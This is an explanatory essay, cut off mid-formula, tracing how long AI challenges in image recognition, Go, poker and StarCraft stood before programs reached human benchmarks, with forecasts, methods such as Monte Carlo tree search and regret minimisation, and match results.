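Researchers released ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs, in 2009, and an annual contest based on it began in 2010. A program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to, and it was marked correct if any guess was right. AI Impacts reports that the best error rate in 2010 was 28.2%. In 2012 a deep neural network now known as AlexNet reduced it to 15.3%. AlexNet learned visual features from the training pictures instead of relying on features designed by people. The blogger srconstantin found that the error fell fairly steadily on a logarithmic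 scale from 2010 to 2016, apart from a sharper drop in 2012.

The human baseline came later, from Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on a few hundred pictures to learn the categories, then labelled 1,500 from the test and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, a leading network, got 6.8% of the same pictures wrong. The only other trained annotator did worse than Karpathy. In 2015 a network by Kaiming He and colleagues reached an error rate of 4.49%, which AI Impacts treats as the point when machines passed the human baseline.

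An error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 pictures is about 76 mistakes, which leaves a margin of error of roughly one percentage point either way. Kaiming He's machine result of 4.49% falls inside that margin and comes from a different set of pictures. This evidence alone can't establish when machines passed the human score, but they went on improving after 2015, so the date is unlikely to be far off. The choice of person is a bigger uncertainty, because people don't train for or compete at labelling ImageNet, and nobody knows what a talented specialist would score.

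### Standing times by field and by dataset

| Clock starts with | End | Standing time |
|---|---|---|
| Pierce's letter, 1969 | Switchboard parity, 2017 | 48 years, to a bar he never set |
| ARPA programme, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 | 5 years |
| Switchboard's release, 1992–93 | Parity, 2016 or 2017 | About 24 years |
| Lippmann's human–machine comparison, 1997 | Parity, 2017 | 20 years |
| Early image classifier LeNet, 1998 | Karpathy's score passed, 2015 | 17 years |
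| ImageNet's release, 2009 | Karpathy's score passed, 2015 | 6 years |

Taking the start date and the human score to beat from the same declaration worked for chess but gives absurd results for speech and image recognition. Microsoft published its 5.9% human error rate together with the system that beat it, so that challenge stood for no time. IBM's 5.1% stood for five months and Karpathy's score for about a year. Researchers had been working on the Switchboard and ImageNet datasets for years before anyone properly measured human performance on them, so the datasets' release dates are more useful starting points. Counted from release, the Switchboard challenge stood for about 24 years and the ImageNet challenge for about six.

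Much of that difference comes from when deep neural networks arrived. They transformed speech recognition in 2011, about 18 years after Switchboard became available, whereas AlexNet won three years after ImageNet did. Only ImageNet fits the common claim that breakthroughs follow their datasets by about three years. After these breakthroughs, speech recognition took another five or six years to reach the human score, and image recognition took three.

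## Go, 1968 to 2017

Deep neural networks also met the challenge of Go, the board game that critics of Deep Blue had presented as the harder test. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Three years earlier, one of the leading Go programmers had guessed that a machine might need ten years to beat professionals without a head start.

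In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A weaker player can begin with several stones already in place, and each handicap stone makes up for about one amateur grade. Amateur grades rise from 30-kyu to 1-kyu and then from 1-dan to about 7-dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1-dan to 9-dan.

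### The first program and the Ing Prize

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. The Ke Jie match came 49 years later, but Zobrist had not set a standard for later programs to meet.

The Ing Foundation of Taiwan ran a yearly tournament for Go programs from 1985 to 2000, and the winner could play people for larger prizes. computer-go.info, a website that records matches between people and Go programs, lists 14 of these prizes. The smallest, 100,000 Taiwanese dollars, was for winning two games out of three with a 17-stone handicap. The largest, 40 million Taiwanese dollars (about US$1.4 million in 1997), was for winning four games out of seven with no handicap.

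Accounts differ on whom a program had to beat to win the top prize. *Million-dollar prize on offer* (computer-go.info, 1998) describes the opponents as young players about as strong as Europe's best, while *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997) says the program had to beat a human champion.

Programs won only the four easiest prizes, at 17 stones in 1991, 15 and 13 in 1995, and 11 in 1997. No program won the next prize, at nine stones, before the offer expired after the last championship in November 2000. That championship's winning program lost all three of its nine-stone games to local youngsters, according to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*.

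The prize money was no longer available, but a machine could still meet the challenge's standard. AlphaGo did so in March 2016 by winning four of its five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The Ing challenge had therefore stood for about 31 years, counting from 1985. This is the best single figure for Go because the challenge had both a date and a standard for success. The start is slightly uncertain because the first tournament used small 9-by-9 boards and the top prize may have been introduced slightly later. If the opponents would have been trainees, the challenge was met only five months earlier, when AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui.

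### Why chess methods failed

A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore requires examining about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. The New York Times estimated that a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead, even with pruning. David Fotland, who wrote the leading program The Many Faces of Go, told the newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

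Even a machine that could search that far could not have identified the best of the final positions. Shannon's chess formula works because a queen is nearly always worth more than a knight. In Go all the stones are identical, and a stone's worth depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it. Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that working out whether one group of stones will survive can require examining between a thousand and a million positions. A typical game has more than ten such groups at once, and the fate of one can change the fate of its neighbours.

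Evaluation was probably the worse of the two problems. Hsu pointed out that alpha-beta pruning cuts the effective number of choices per turn to about its square root, from 250 to about 16. Null-move pruning abandons a line early if a player would still be doing well after skipping a turn. Hsu argued that the two techniques together reduce the number to about its fourth root, or four. He estimated that a machine no faster than Deep Blue could then look 12 moves ahead in Go, though without properly evaluating the positions it reached.

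Most programmers tried to code the missing judgement by hand. Fotland's program could recognise about 1,100 patterns of stones and had some 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. It used them to pick five or ten moves worth considering. This was enough to win the early Ing prizes, but writing down what an expert sees on the board was slow, and progress had stalled by the end of the 1990s.

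### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom found a way to do without an evaluation formula. His program, Crazy Stone, used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which evaluates a position by playing random games from it. If the program wins 73% of the random games that follow move A and 54% of those that follow move B, A is probably the better move.

*Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes the method as a cycle of four steps. The program starts at the current position and follows promising moves to the edge of the tree it has built. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends. It adds the result to the record of every position along the path, then adds one new position to the tree. It repeats the cycle until its time runs out.

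The program has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári published an influential rule for this in September 2006. At each branch, the program takes the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where w is the number of wins in n trials of that move, N is the number of trials of all the moves together, and c sets how strongly the program favours the unknown. Suppose that c is 1 and that there have been 100 trials. A move with 60 wins in 90 trials gets 0.67 + 0.23 = 0.90, and a move with 5 wins in 10 gets 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. The program tries the second move next, because ten games say little about it. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most wins, since 65,000 wins in 100,000 trials are better evidence than 7 in 10.

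Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors had done little for Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Tree search changed this, because many processors could share the work. The same page has a rule for converting results against professionals into amateur grades. It puts a 1-dan professional at 6⅓ amateur dan, adds a third of a grade for each further professional dan, and counts an n-stone handicap as n − ½ grades. Applying the rule to some of the best wins gives these strengths, with 1-kyu as zero:

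| Date | Winning program | Professional opponent | Handicap | Implied amateur dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8-dan | 9 stones | 0.2 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan | 7 stones | 0.8 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6-dan | 5 stones | 3.5 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan | 4 stones | 5.5 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9-dan | 4 stones | 5.5 |

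These are single games on very different computers, but a separate record is consistent with them. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* reports that Zen rose from 1-dan in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012 on KGS, a server where people and programs play online. In March 2012 a member of a Go forum wrote in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* that many people had expected programs to stall once they reached the dan grades, but that they hadn't. Progress stalled at about that time, and for the next three and a half years no program on computer-go.info's list beat a professional with a handicap of fewer than four stones.

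### A hundred years, ten years, or no date

The longest well-known forecast came two months after Deep Blue's victory. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times in July 1997, and added "maybe even longer". His reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. This was a fair description of the programs, but it left out how fast they were improving. Between 1991 and 1997 the winning handicap in the Ing matches fell by about one stone a year, a rate that would have brought programs level with the trainees in about 2008. The programs then missed the next prize three years running, so this projection would have been too optimistic, though still much closer than a hundred years.

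Hsu wrote in October 2007 that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years". A machine beat Ke Jie five months before the ten years were up. But Hsu wrongly expected the machine to win by brute force, on hardware about a million times as fast as Deep Blue, with Monte Carlo methods playing no significant part.

After Crazy Stone beat Yoda in March 2014, Coulom was asked when a machine would win without a handicap. He answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added, "But I do not like to make predictions." Wired published the exchange that May, and a blog post, *The Mystery of Go* (2014), reprints it. In July, Schaeffer and his co-authors, who had built a strong Go program, declined to give a date. They wrote that progress had slowed but programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans.

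The guess had become firmer by January 2016, when DeepMind announced its first victory over a professional. Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that experts had predicted "at least another 10 years". The scientific paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), described the victory as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away".

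Experts had no consensus that superhuman Go was a decade away. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion and called agreement on a decade "hardly unanimous". In 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on poker programs, how long it would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, had extrapolated the trend in computer Go in 2011 and estimated four years.

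| Forecast made | Forecaster | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Hut | 100 years, maybe longer | 2097 or later |
| October 1998 | computer-go.info | At least 10 years | 2008 or later |
| October 2007 | Hsu | Within 10 years | By 2017 |
| 2011 | Yamashita | 4 years | 2015 |
| May 2014 | Coulom | Maybe 10 years | 2024 |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues | "Eventually" | None |
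| 2015 | Bowling | 5 years at most | By 2020 |

Amateurs were just as divided. In a forum thread from about 2011, *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, one player guessed ten years, and a reply to Althofer's *Provocative Question* guessed about five "at least". Ten years was a popular guess, based on intuition. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, Robert Hearn extrapolated to 32 years, assuming no improvement in the Monte Carlo method. He found this surprisingly long because ten years seemed "intuitively reasonable".

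### Did the curve support a decade?

In spring 2014, a forecast of when programs would reach the level of a 9-dan professional depended on which wins it used. A straight line from MoGo's win in 2008 to Zen's in March 2012 reaches that level in July 2014. A line from MoGo's win to Crazy Stone's in March 2014 reaches it in November 2017. The starting point is uncertain, though. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* says Kim thought MoGo played at 2- or 3-dan level, well above the 0.2 in the table. Starting from 2.5 instead moves the second date to September 2020.

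Extrapolating the six-year trend gave a wait of three and a half to six and a half years. A ten-year estimate required giving a lot of weight to the two flat years since 2012, which gave no date on their own. The Lindy rule, under which things that have lasted a long time are expected to keep lasting, would have added decades. Coulom's guess of ten years was a reasonable compromise between the long trend and the recent stall, and he had said he didn't trust it.

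One reader who commented on *The Mystery of Go* in May 2014 also guessed ten years, but thought it hard to say because Go research received so little money. Another asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, then added that this would not match the best programs. Within two years a large company had funded this research and shown that the method worked.

### What broke the curve

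The first sign came in December 2014 from a neural network that Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey had trained to predict the moves of human professionals. It won 86% of its games against the older program GNU Go without looking ahead, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

AlphaGo combined networks of this kind with tree search. Its *policy network* gives a probability to each possible move, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible ones. Its *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, the evaluation that earlier Go programs had lacked.

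DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves by strong human players, until it predicted their choice 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. The network then improved through *reinforcement learning*, in which it played thousands of games against versions of itself and became more likely to choose moves that led to wins. DeepMind also used these games to train the value network.

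During a game, AlphaGo repeats much the same cycle as Crazy Stone. It gives priority to moves that the policy network rates highly and that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. At the edge of the search tree, it combines the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. Silver and Hassabis report that Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo.

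Brundage gave much of the credit to hardware and staff. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program, darkforest, had one or two. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any other Go program he knew of. On its smallest test setup, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Extra hardware alone raised its rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional level.

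But hardware alone had not been enough before. In 2008 MoGo ran on an 800-node supercomputer and still needed a nine-stone handicap. Neural networks made the extra machines useful, and they helped small teams too. Darkforest gained two or three grades in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen that reportedly used neural networks briefly reached 7-dan on KGS in January 2016. The stall was therefore ending before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo, though Google's money probably brought the final result forward. In 2017 a later version of Zen won one of three games against leading professionals from China, Korea and Japan.

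### The three matches

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, behind closed doors in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. It won all five formal games, while Fan won two of the five informal games, which were played at a faster pace. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap, and it came 17 months after Coulom's ten-year estimate was published.

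A 2-dan professional is well below the world's best. Lee Sedol, whom Silver and Hassabis called the top player of the past decade, said he was confident of winning. The day before the match, Brundage published a rough extrapolation from DeepMind's tests, which suggested that more thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo up to Lee's level. AlphaGo and Lee played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth.

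Ke Jie was ranked first in the world when he lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, between 23 and 27 May 2017. March 2016 is the right end date for beating a player of world-champion class, and May 2017 for beating the top-ranked player. Three games are too few to prove who was stronger, but Grace supports the 2017 date with a result DeepMind published that October. A new version of AlphaGo, which had learned entirely from games against itself, beat the Ke Jie version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version could win even 12% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half. The argument assumes that results between two programs carry over to games against people, which is not always true in Go.

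### Beating the programs by learning their faults

People were exploiting Go programs long before AlphaGo. In 1997 HandTalk, given an 11-stone handicap, won two of three games against trainees of about 6-dan strength. The next year Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur about ten grades weaker than the trainees, gave HandTalk at least 17 stones and won. He had played it many times and learned its faults, although his commercial copy may have been weaker than the tournament version. According to computer-go.info, someone who keeps playing the same program can improve by nine stones or more against it. Monte Carlo programs were harder to exploit because their randomness made it difficult to set up the same mistake twice.

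The attacks on KataGo that began in 2022 showed that much stronger programs could have similar faults. In the best-known attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until too late to save the stones. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

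KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested that repair and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of the repairs stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

AlphaGo's victories, then, arguably did not prove it superior in every position. It may have had the same fault as KataGo, which uses a similar combination of networks and search, but DeepMind retired it after the Ke Jie match and outsiders never got to attack it. Gailly had months to study a copy of HandTalk, but Lee and Ke had no copy of AlphaGo. With one, they might have found a weakness and held out longer. But the Ing rules did not require a program without weaknesses, so the end date stays at March 2016.

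## Poker, 1998 to 2019

A Canadian group declared poker a challenge for AI in 1998. Poker players hide their cards, which defeats the search methods that won at chess and Go. Machines beat professionals at a simple two-player version in 2008, at two-player poker with unrestricted bets in the winter of 2016–17, and at six-player tables in 2019. The challenge therefore stood for 10 to 21 years, depending on the version.

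All the matches used Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in stages, with four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. If all but one player fold, the remaining player wins the pot. Otherwise, the best five-card hand wins. *Limit* rules fix the size of each bet, while *no-limit* rules let players bet everything they have.

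### The Alberta challenge

In *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research*, Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998) at the University of Alberta set out to build a program that played hold'em at "world-championship caliber". They thought Deep Blue had only confirmed the power of brute-force search, and they wanted a game that required deception, risk management and a sense of how several opponents play. They also quoted Koller and Pfeffer, who had written software for solving small games with hidden information and who thought in 1997 that it was unlikely anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

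The group's first program, Loki, evaluated its hand by comparing it with every hand an opponent could hold. If Loki held an ace and a queen and the first three shared cards were a three, a four and a jack, there were 1,081 such hands. Loki's hand beat 628 of them and tied with nine, so it had about a 58% chance of being better than a random hand. Against five opponents, its chance of being the best hand fell to 7%. A later program, Poki, also built a statistical model of each opponent. *The Challenge of Poker* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2002) rated Poki's play as reasonably strong but well short of world class.

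### Why hidden cards change the problem

The value of a bet depends on how the opponent interprets it. Suppose the pot holds $100, a player makes a final bet of $100, and the opponent has a hand that can beat only a bluff. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should always fold if the player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the player bluffs more often. A good player therefore needs a *mixed strategy*, which gives each action a probability. The right probability of bluffing with a weak hand depends on how often the player would make the same bet with a strong one, so a program also has to work out how it would play hands it doesn't hold.

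In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why ordinary search fails. One player chooses first and hides the choice. If that player is a program that looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will pick each reply a third of the time, it calculates that rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero. It might then choose rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would switch to paper.

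The usual goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, provided the players take turns in the better seat. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003), Billings, Burch and colleagues computed the first rough equilibrium for complete two-player hold'em. They shrank the game from about 10^18 positions to models of about 10^7 using *abstraction*, which treats similar situations as identical.

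### Counterfactual regret minimisation

In 2007 the Alberta group introduced *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a method that could handle much larger games. The program plays against itself, starting with random choices. At each decision point it keeps a running total, called *regret*, of how much better each action would have done than the program's actual mix of actions.

After a practice hand, the program returns to one player's decisions and works out what each action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy. It then updates the totals:

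new regret = old regret + result of the action − average result of the current mix.

The next time it reaches that decision, it ignores actions with negative totals and chooses among the others in proportion to their regret. Here is an invented example, with results in chips:

| | Fold | Call | Raise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Result | −2 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
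| Regret after first update | −3 | +1 | +2 | |
| New probabilities | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | |
| Result | −2 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Regret after second update | −5 | +3 | +1 | |
| New probabilities | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | |

Raising looked best at first, so the program raised more. The opponent, learning the same way, began to call with better hands, and raising became less attractive. The full method also weights each update by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to that decision.

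The strategy can keep swinging, but in two-player games of this kind, its average over all the practice hands approaches an equilibrium. The program doesn't need human games to learn.

### Two-player limit: Polaris and Cepheus

Luck makes poker results hard to interpret. Players measure winnings in *big blinds*, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A professional hopes to win at least five big blinds per 100 hands from an opponent. In two-player limit poker, a player typically wins or loses about five big blinds on a single hand, so a good player can easily be behind after thousands of hands.

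Alberta's program Polaris therefore played *duplicate* matches, in which two people played separate copies of the program, and the cards dealt to the person in one game went to the program in the other. In July 2007 it narrowly lost to the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. A year later it faced seven players, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom other professionals widely regarded as the best in the world at two-player limit poker. According to *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008), Polaris could by then recognise common styles of play and switch strategies to counter them. It won three matches, lost two and drew one.

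The results table from Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (2008) adds up to a win of $195,000 for Polaris over 6,000 hands, or about 3.3 big blinds per 100. That is roughly one standard error, so luck could easily have produced it. Johanson, one of Polaris's builders, later reanalysed the hands with a method that removes much of the luck, partly by considering the other cards Polaris might have held. Johanson's *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016) concluded with 95% confidence that Polaris had deserved its win in 2008, and that it had also been the favourite in the 2007 match it lost. The challenge was to beat the professionals, though, so July 2008 remains the end date.

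In January 2015 the Alberta group essentially solved this version of poker. Their program, Cepheus, ran a faster form of regret minimisation on 200 computers for 68 days. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a tenth of a big blind per 100 hands from it on average. Someone who played 12 hours a day for 70 years could not reliably distinguish that from perfect play. The result came about 18 years after Koller and Pfeffer doubted that poker would ever be solved, though it covered only the smallest version that people play competitively.

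### Two-player no-limit: DeepStack and Libratus

Two-player limit hold'em has about 10^14 decision points, and the no-limit game has more than 10^160. Programs for the no-limit game planned for a few bet sizes and rounded the rest, which left large weaknesses. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a suitable opponent could win over 300 big blinds per 100 hands from each of four programs that used this method, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

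DeepStack, built mainly at Alberta, instead worked out a new strategy every time it had to act. It tracked how likely it was to hold each possible hand, given its play so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. This let it solve the next part of the game without contradicting its earlier play. Where its search stopped, a neural network trained on millions of random poker situations estimated what every hand was worth to each player.

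Between 7 November and 12 December 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries. It won 49 big blinds per 100 hands. After a correction for luck, the figure was 48.6, more than 20 standard errors above zero. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands requested, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, who built the rival program Libratus, objected that these professionals did not specialise in two-player no-limit. The objection is fair, and the huge margin supports it. Their paper *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus's match against four leading specialists: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The four played 120,000 hands over 20 days for a share of $200,000. Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of them.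 If the players had been equal, a result this good would have had about a 0.02% chance. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final lead, on 30 January 2017, as $1,766,250 in chips.

Libratus computed an outline strategy in advance and followed it in the early betting rounds. Later in a hand, it calculated a more detailed plan that aimed to leave the opponent no better off than under the outline, whatever cards the opponent held. The specialists had almost three weeks to look for weaknesses, but each night Libratus repaired some of them by working out replies to some of the opening bet sizes that the specialists had used most and that its outline covered badly.

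### Six players: Pluribus

In January 2016, the week DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win over a professional, Discover magazine called ten-player no-limit poker "the final vestige of our recreational supremacy". In the article, Engelking's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*, experts said the obstacles were chance, hidden information and psychology. Three and a half years later, Brown and Sandholm announced that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit poker.

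Searching to the end of a hand, as Libratus did, takes far more computing with extra players, so Pluribus looked only a short way ahead. To avoid the rock-paper-scissors mistake, it assumed that each player could then continue in any of four ways: by following its precomputed strategy, or by leaning towards folding, calling or raising. Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that this shorter search reduced the computing needed by a factor of at least 100,000. Computing the basic strategy took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. During play, Pluribus needed only two processors, far fewer than AlphaGo.

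Brown and Sandholm tested it in two ways:

| Test | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus and five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus and one professional | 10,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.014 |

The five professionals in the first test came from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. In the second test, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands. Facebook, which helped develop Pluribus, reported that the program would have won about $5 a hand in the first test if each chip were worth a dollar, and that professionals considered this a decisive margin.

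The statistical evidence for Pluribus is much weaker than for Libratus. The p-values come from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better. A two-tailed test, which DeepStack's team used, would give about 0.056 for the first result, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The players also happened to play 13 extra hands, and including them would have raised the win rate from 4.8 to 5.1. Still, both results favoured Pluribus, and luck is unlikely to explain the two together.

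There is also no proof that Pluribus plays an equilibrium, because the guarantee behind regret minimisation covers only two-player games of the kind described above. Even an equilibrium strategy might not protect a player at a six-player table. Brown and Sandholm give the example of several lemonade sellers on a circular beach who each want to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each seller picks a different arrangement, two of them may end up side by side.

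The professionals had little time to find weaknesses in Pluribus. The 13 players averaged about 3,800 hands each over 12 days, compared with 30,000 for each of Libratus's opponents. Brown and Sandholm took Pluribus's fairly steady winnings as a sign that the players had found no weakness to exploit. That is weak evidence, because people with unlimited access to the Go program KataGo later found ways to beat it. Brown and Sandholm kept Pluribus's code private because people play poker for money, so outsiders could not test it in the same way.

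In their 1998 paper, Billings and his colleagues were wrong to consider opponent modeling essential, since Pluribus did not adapt its strategy to its opponents. The psychology that worried Discover's experts also turned out to be unnecessary, at least in online play, where players cannot see each other's faces.

### Standing times

| Version and bar | Machine | Date | Since the 1998 paper | Since the 2002 paper |
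|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit, beating professionals | Polaris | July 2008 | 10 years | 6½ years |
| Two-player limit, near-perfect play | Cepheus | January 2015 | 16½ years | 13 years |
| Two-player no-limit, beating professionals | DeepStack | December 2016 | 18½ years | 15 years |
| Two-player no-limit, beating top specialists | Libratus | January 2017 | 18½ years | 15 years |
| Six-player no-limit, beating professionals | Pluribus | July 2019 | 21 years | 17½ years |

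The best single figure is 21 years. Billings and his colleagues chose poker partly because it has many competing players, so the two-player results don't meet their challenge. Pluribus's result doesn't match it exactly either, because they described hold'em as a game for eight to ten people and Pluribus played at tables of six. Discover's challenge was to win a World Series of Poker bracelet, a tournament prize, which is further from what Pluribus did. In a tournament, players' chip counts change from hand to hand, while Pluribus and its opponents started every hand with the same amount.

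Sandholm described six-player poker as a milestone "open for decades" in a statement from Carnegie Mellon University. That is about right if the count starts in 1998, which gives 21 years. Starting from Findler's 1977 publication on a poker program would double that to 42 years. But Findler's program played a different game, five-card draw, and was an attempt to model human thinking.

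## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy, 1988 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, large AI companies built programs that played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 and the board game Diplomacy at or near the top human level. Academics and hobbyists had worked on StarCraft for 13 years, and on Diplomacy for about 30, before a large laboratory took up either game. Strong results came within about three years of that. None of the three programs beat the best humans in a formal match at the unrestricted game, so the end dates for these challenges are less firm than those for chess and Go.

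### StarCraft before the laboratories

In StarCraft, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. They act at the same time, can control hundreds of units, and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. Blizzard Entertainment released the first game in 1998.

The research challenge dates from August 2003, when Michael Buro of the University of Alberta presented a two-page paper, *Real-Time Strategy Games: A New AI Research Challenge* (Buro, 2003). Existing real-time strategy games had no interface for programs, so Buro's group wrote its own free game and ran contests on it from 2006 to 2009. In 2009 programmers released a software library that let bots play StarCraft, and the first StarCraft contest followed in 2010, with 17 entries for the full game. *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* (Buro and Churchill, 2012) describes the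 goal as winning against human experts but names no opponent or score.

Most bots followed scripted rules based on how experts play, with a more sophisticated method for one part of the game. The 2010 winner steered its flying units with simulated forces of attraction and repulsion. The 2011 runner-up searched for the quickest order for constructing its buildings. Neither approach dealt with strategy. In 2011 Oriol Vinyals, a former professional player, easily beat that year's winning bot, Skynet, which failed to adapt when he changed his plan mid-game.

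Five years later, Vinyals was working at DeepMind. On 4 November 2016 he announced that the company and Blizzard would open StarCraft II, the sequel, to AI researchers. In *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, Vinyals (2016) required programs to act no faster than human hands could, because computers can act extremely fast, which "doesn't necessarily demonstrate intelligence". He also wrote that DeepMind was "still a long way" from being able to challenge a professional.

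### AlphaStar's ten wins and one loss

DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, played its first professionals in secret in December 2018. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and, a week later, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. DeepMind announced the results in a broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa beat a newer version live, making AlphaStar's record 10–1.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that every game used the same map and only one of StarCraft's three races, the Protoss. The win over MaNa, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, is better evidence than the win over TLO, who normally played a different race.

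Vinyals had not expected the victory to come so soon. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that someone at a Blizzard convention on 3 November 2018 asked him whether visitors could play the program that day. Less than seven weeks before it beat MaNa, he replied that it was "still a bit early in the research".

### League training

AlphaStar started by imitating people. For the final version, its neural network learned to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. That training alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

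It then improved through reinforcement learning, as AlphaGo had. The simplest form is *self-play*, in which a program plays only against its current self. Self-play can cycle through strategies without the program getting any better. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that favours rock will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. StarCraft has similar cycles, because each type of army is weak against some other type.

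*League training* keeps old versions of the program as opponents and adds others whose job is to find faults. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used three kinds of program:

- *Main agents* try to beat everyone in the league.
- *Main exploiters* play only to find weaknesses in the main agents.
- *League exploiters* look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

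An exploiter only has to find one trick that beats a main agent. The main agent will then keep facing that trick until it learns to counter it.

A main agent spent about half its games on past members of the league, and the choice of opponent favoured the difficult ones. An opponent that the agent beats with probability x gets a weight of

(1 − x)^p,

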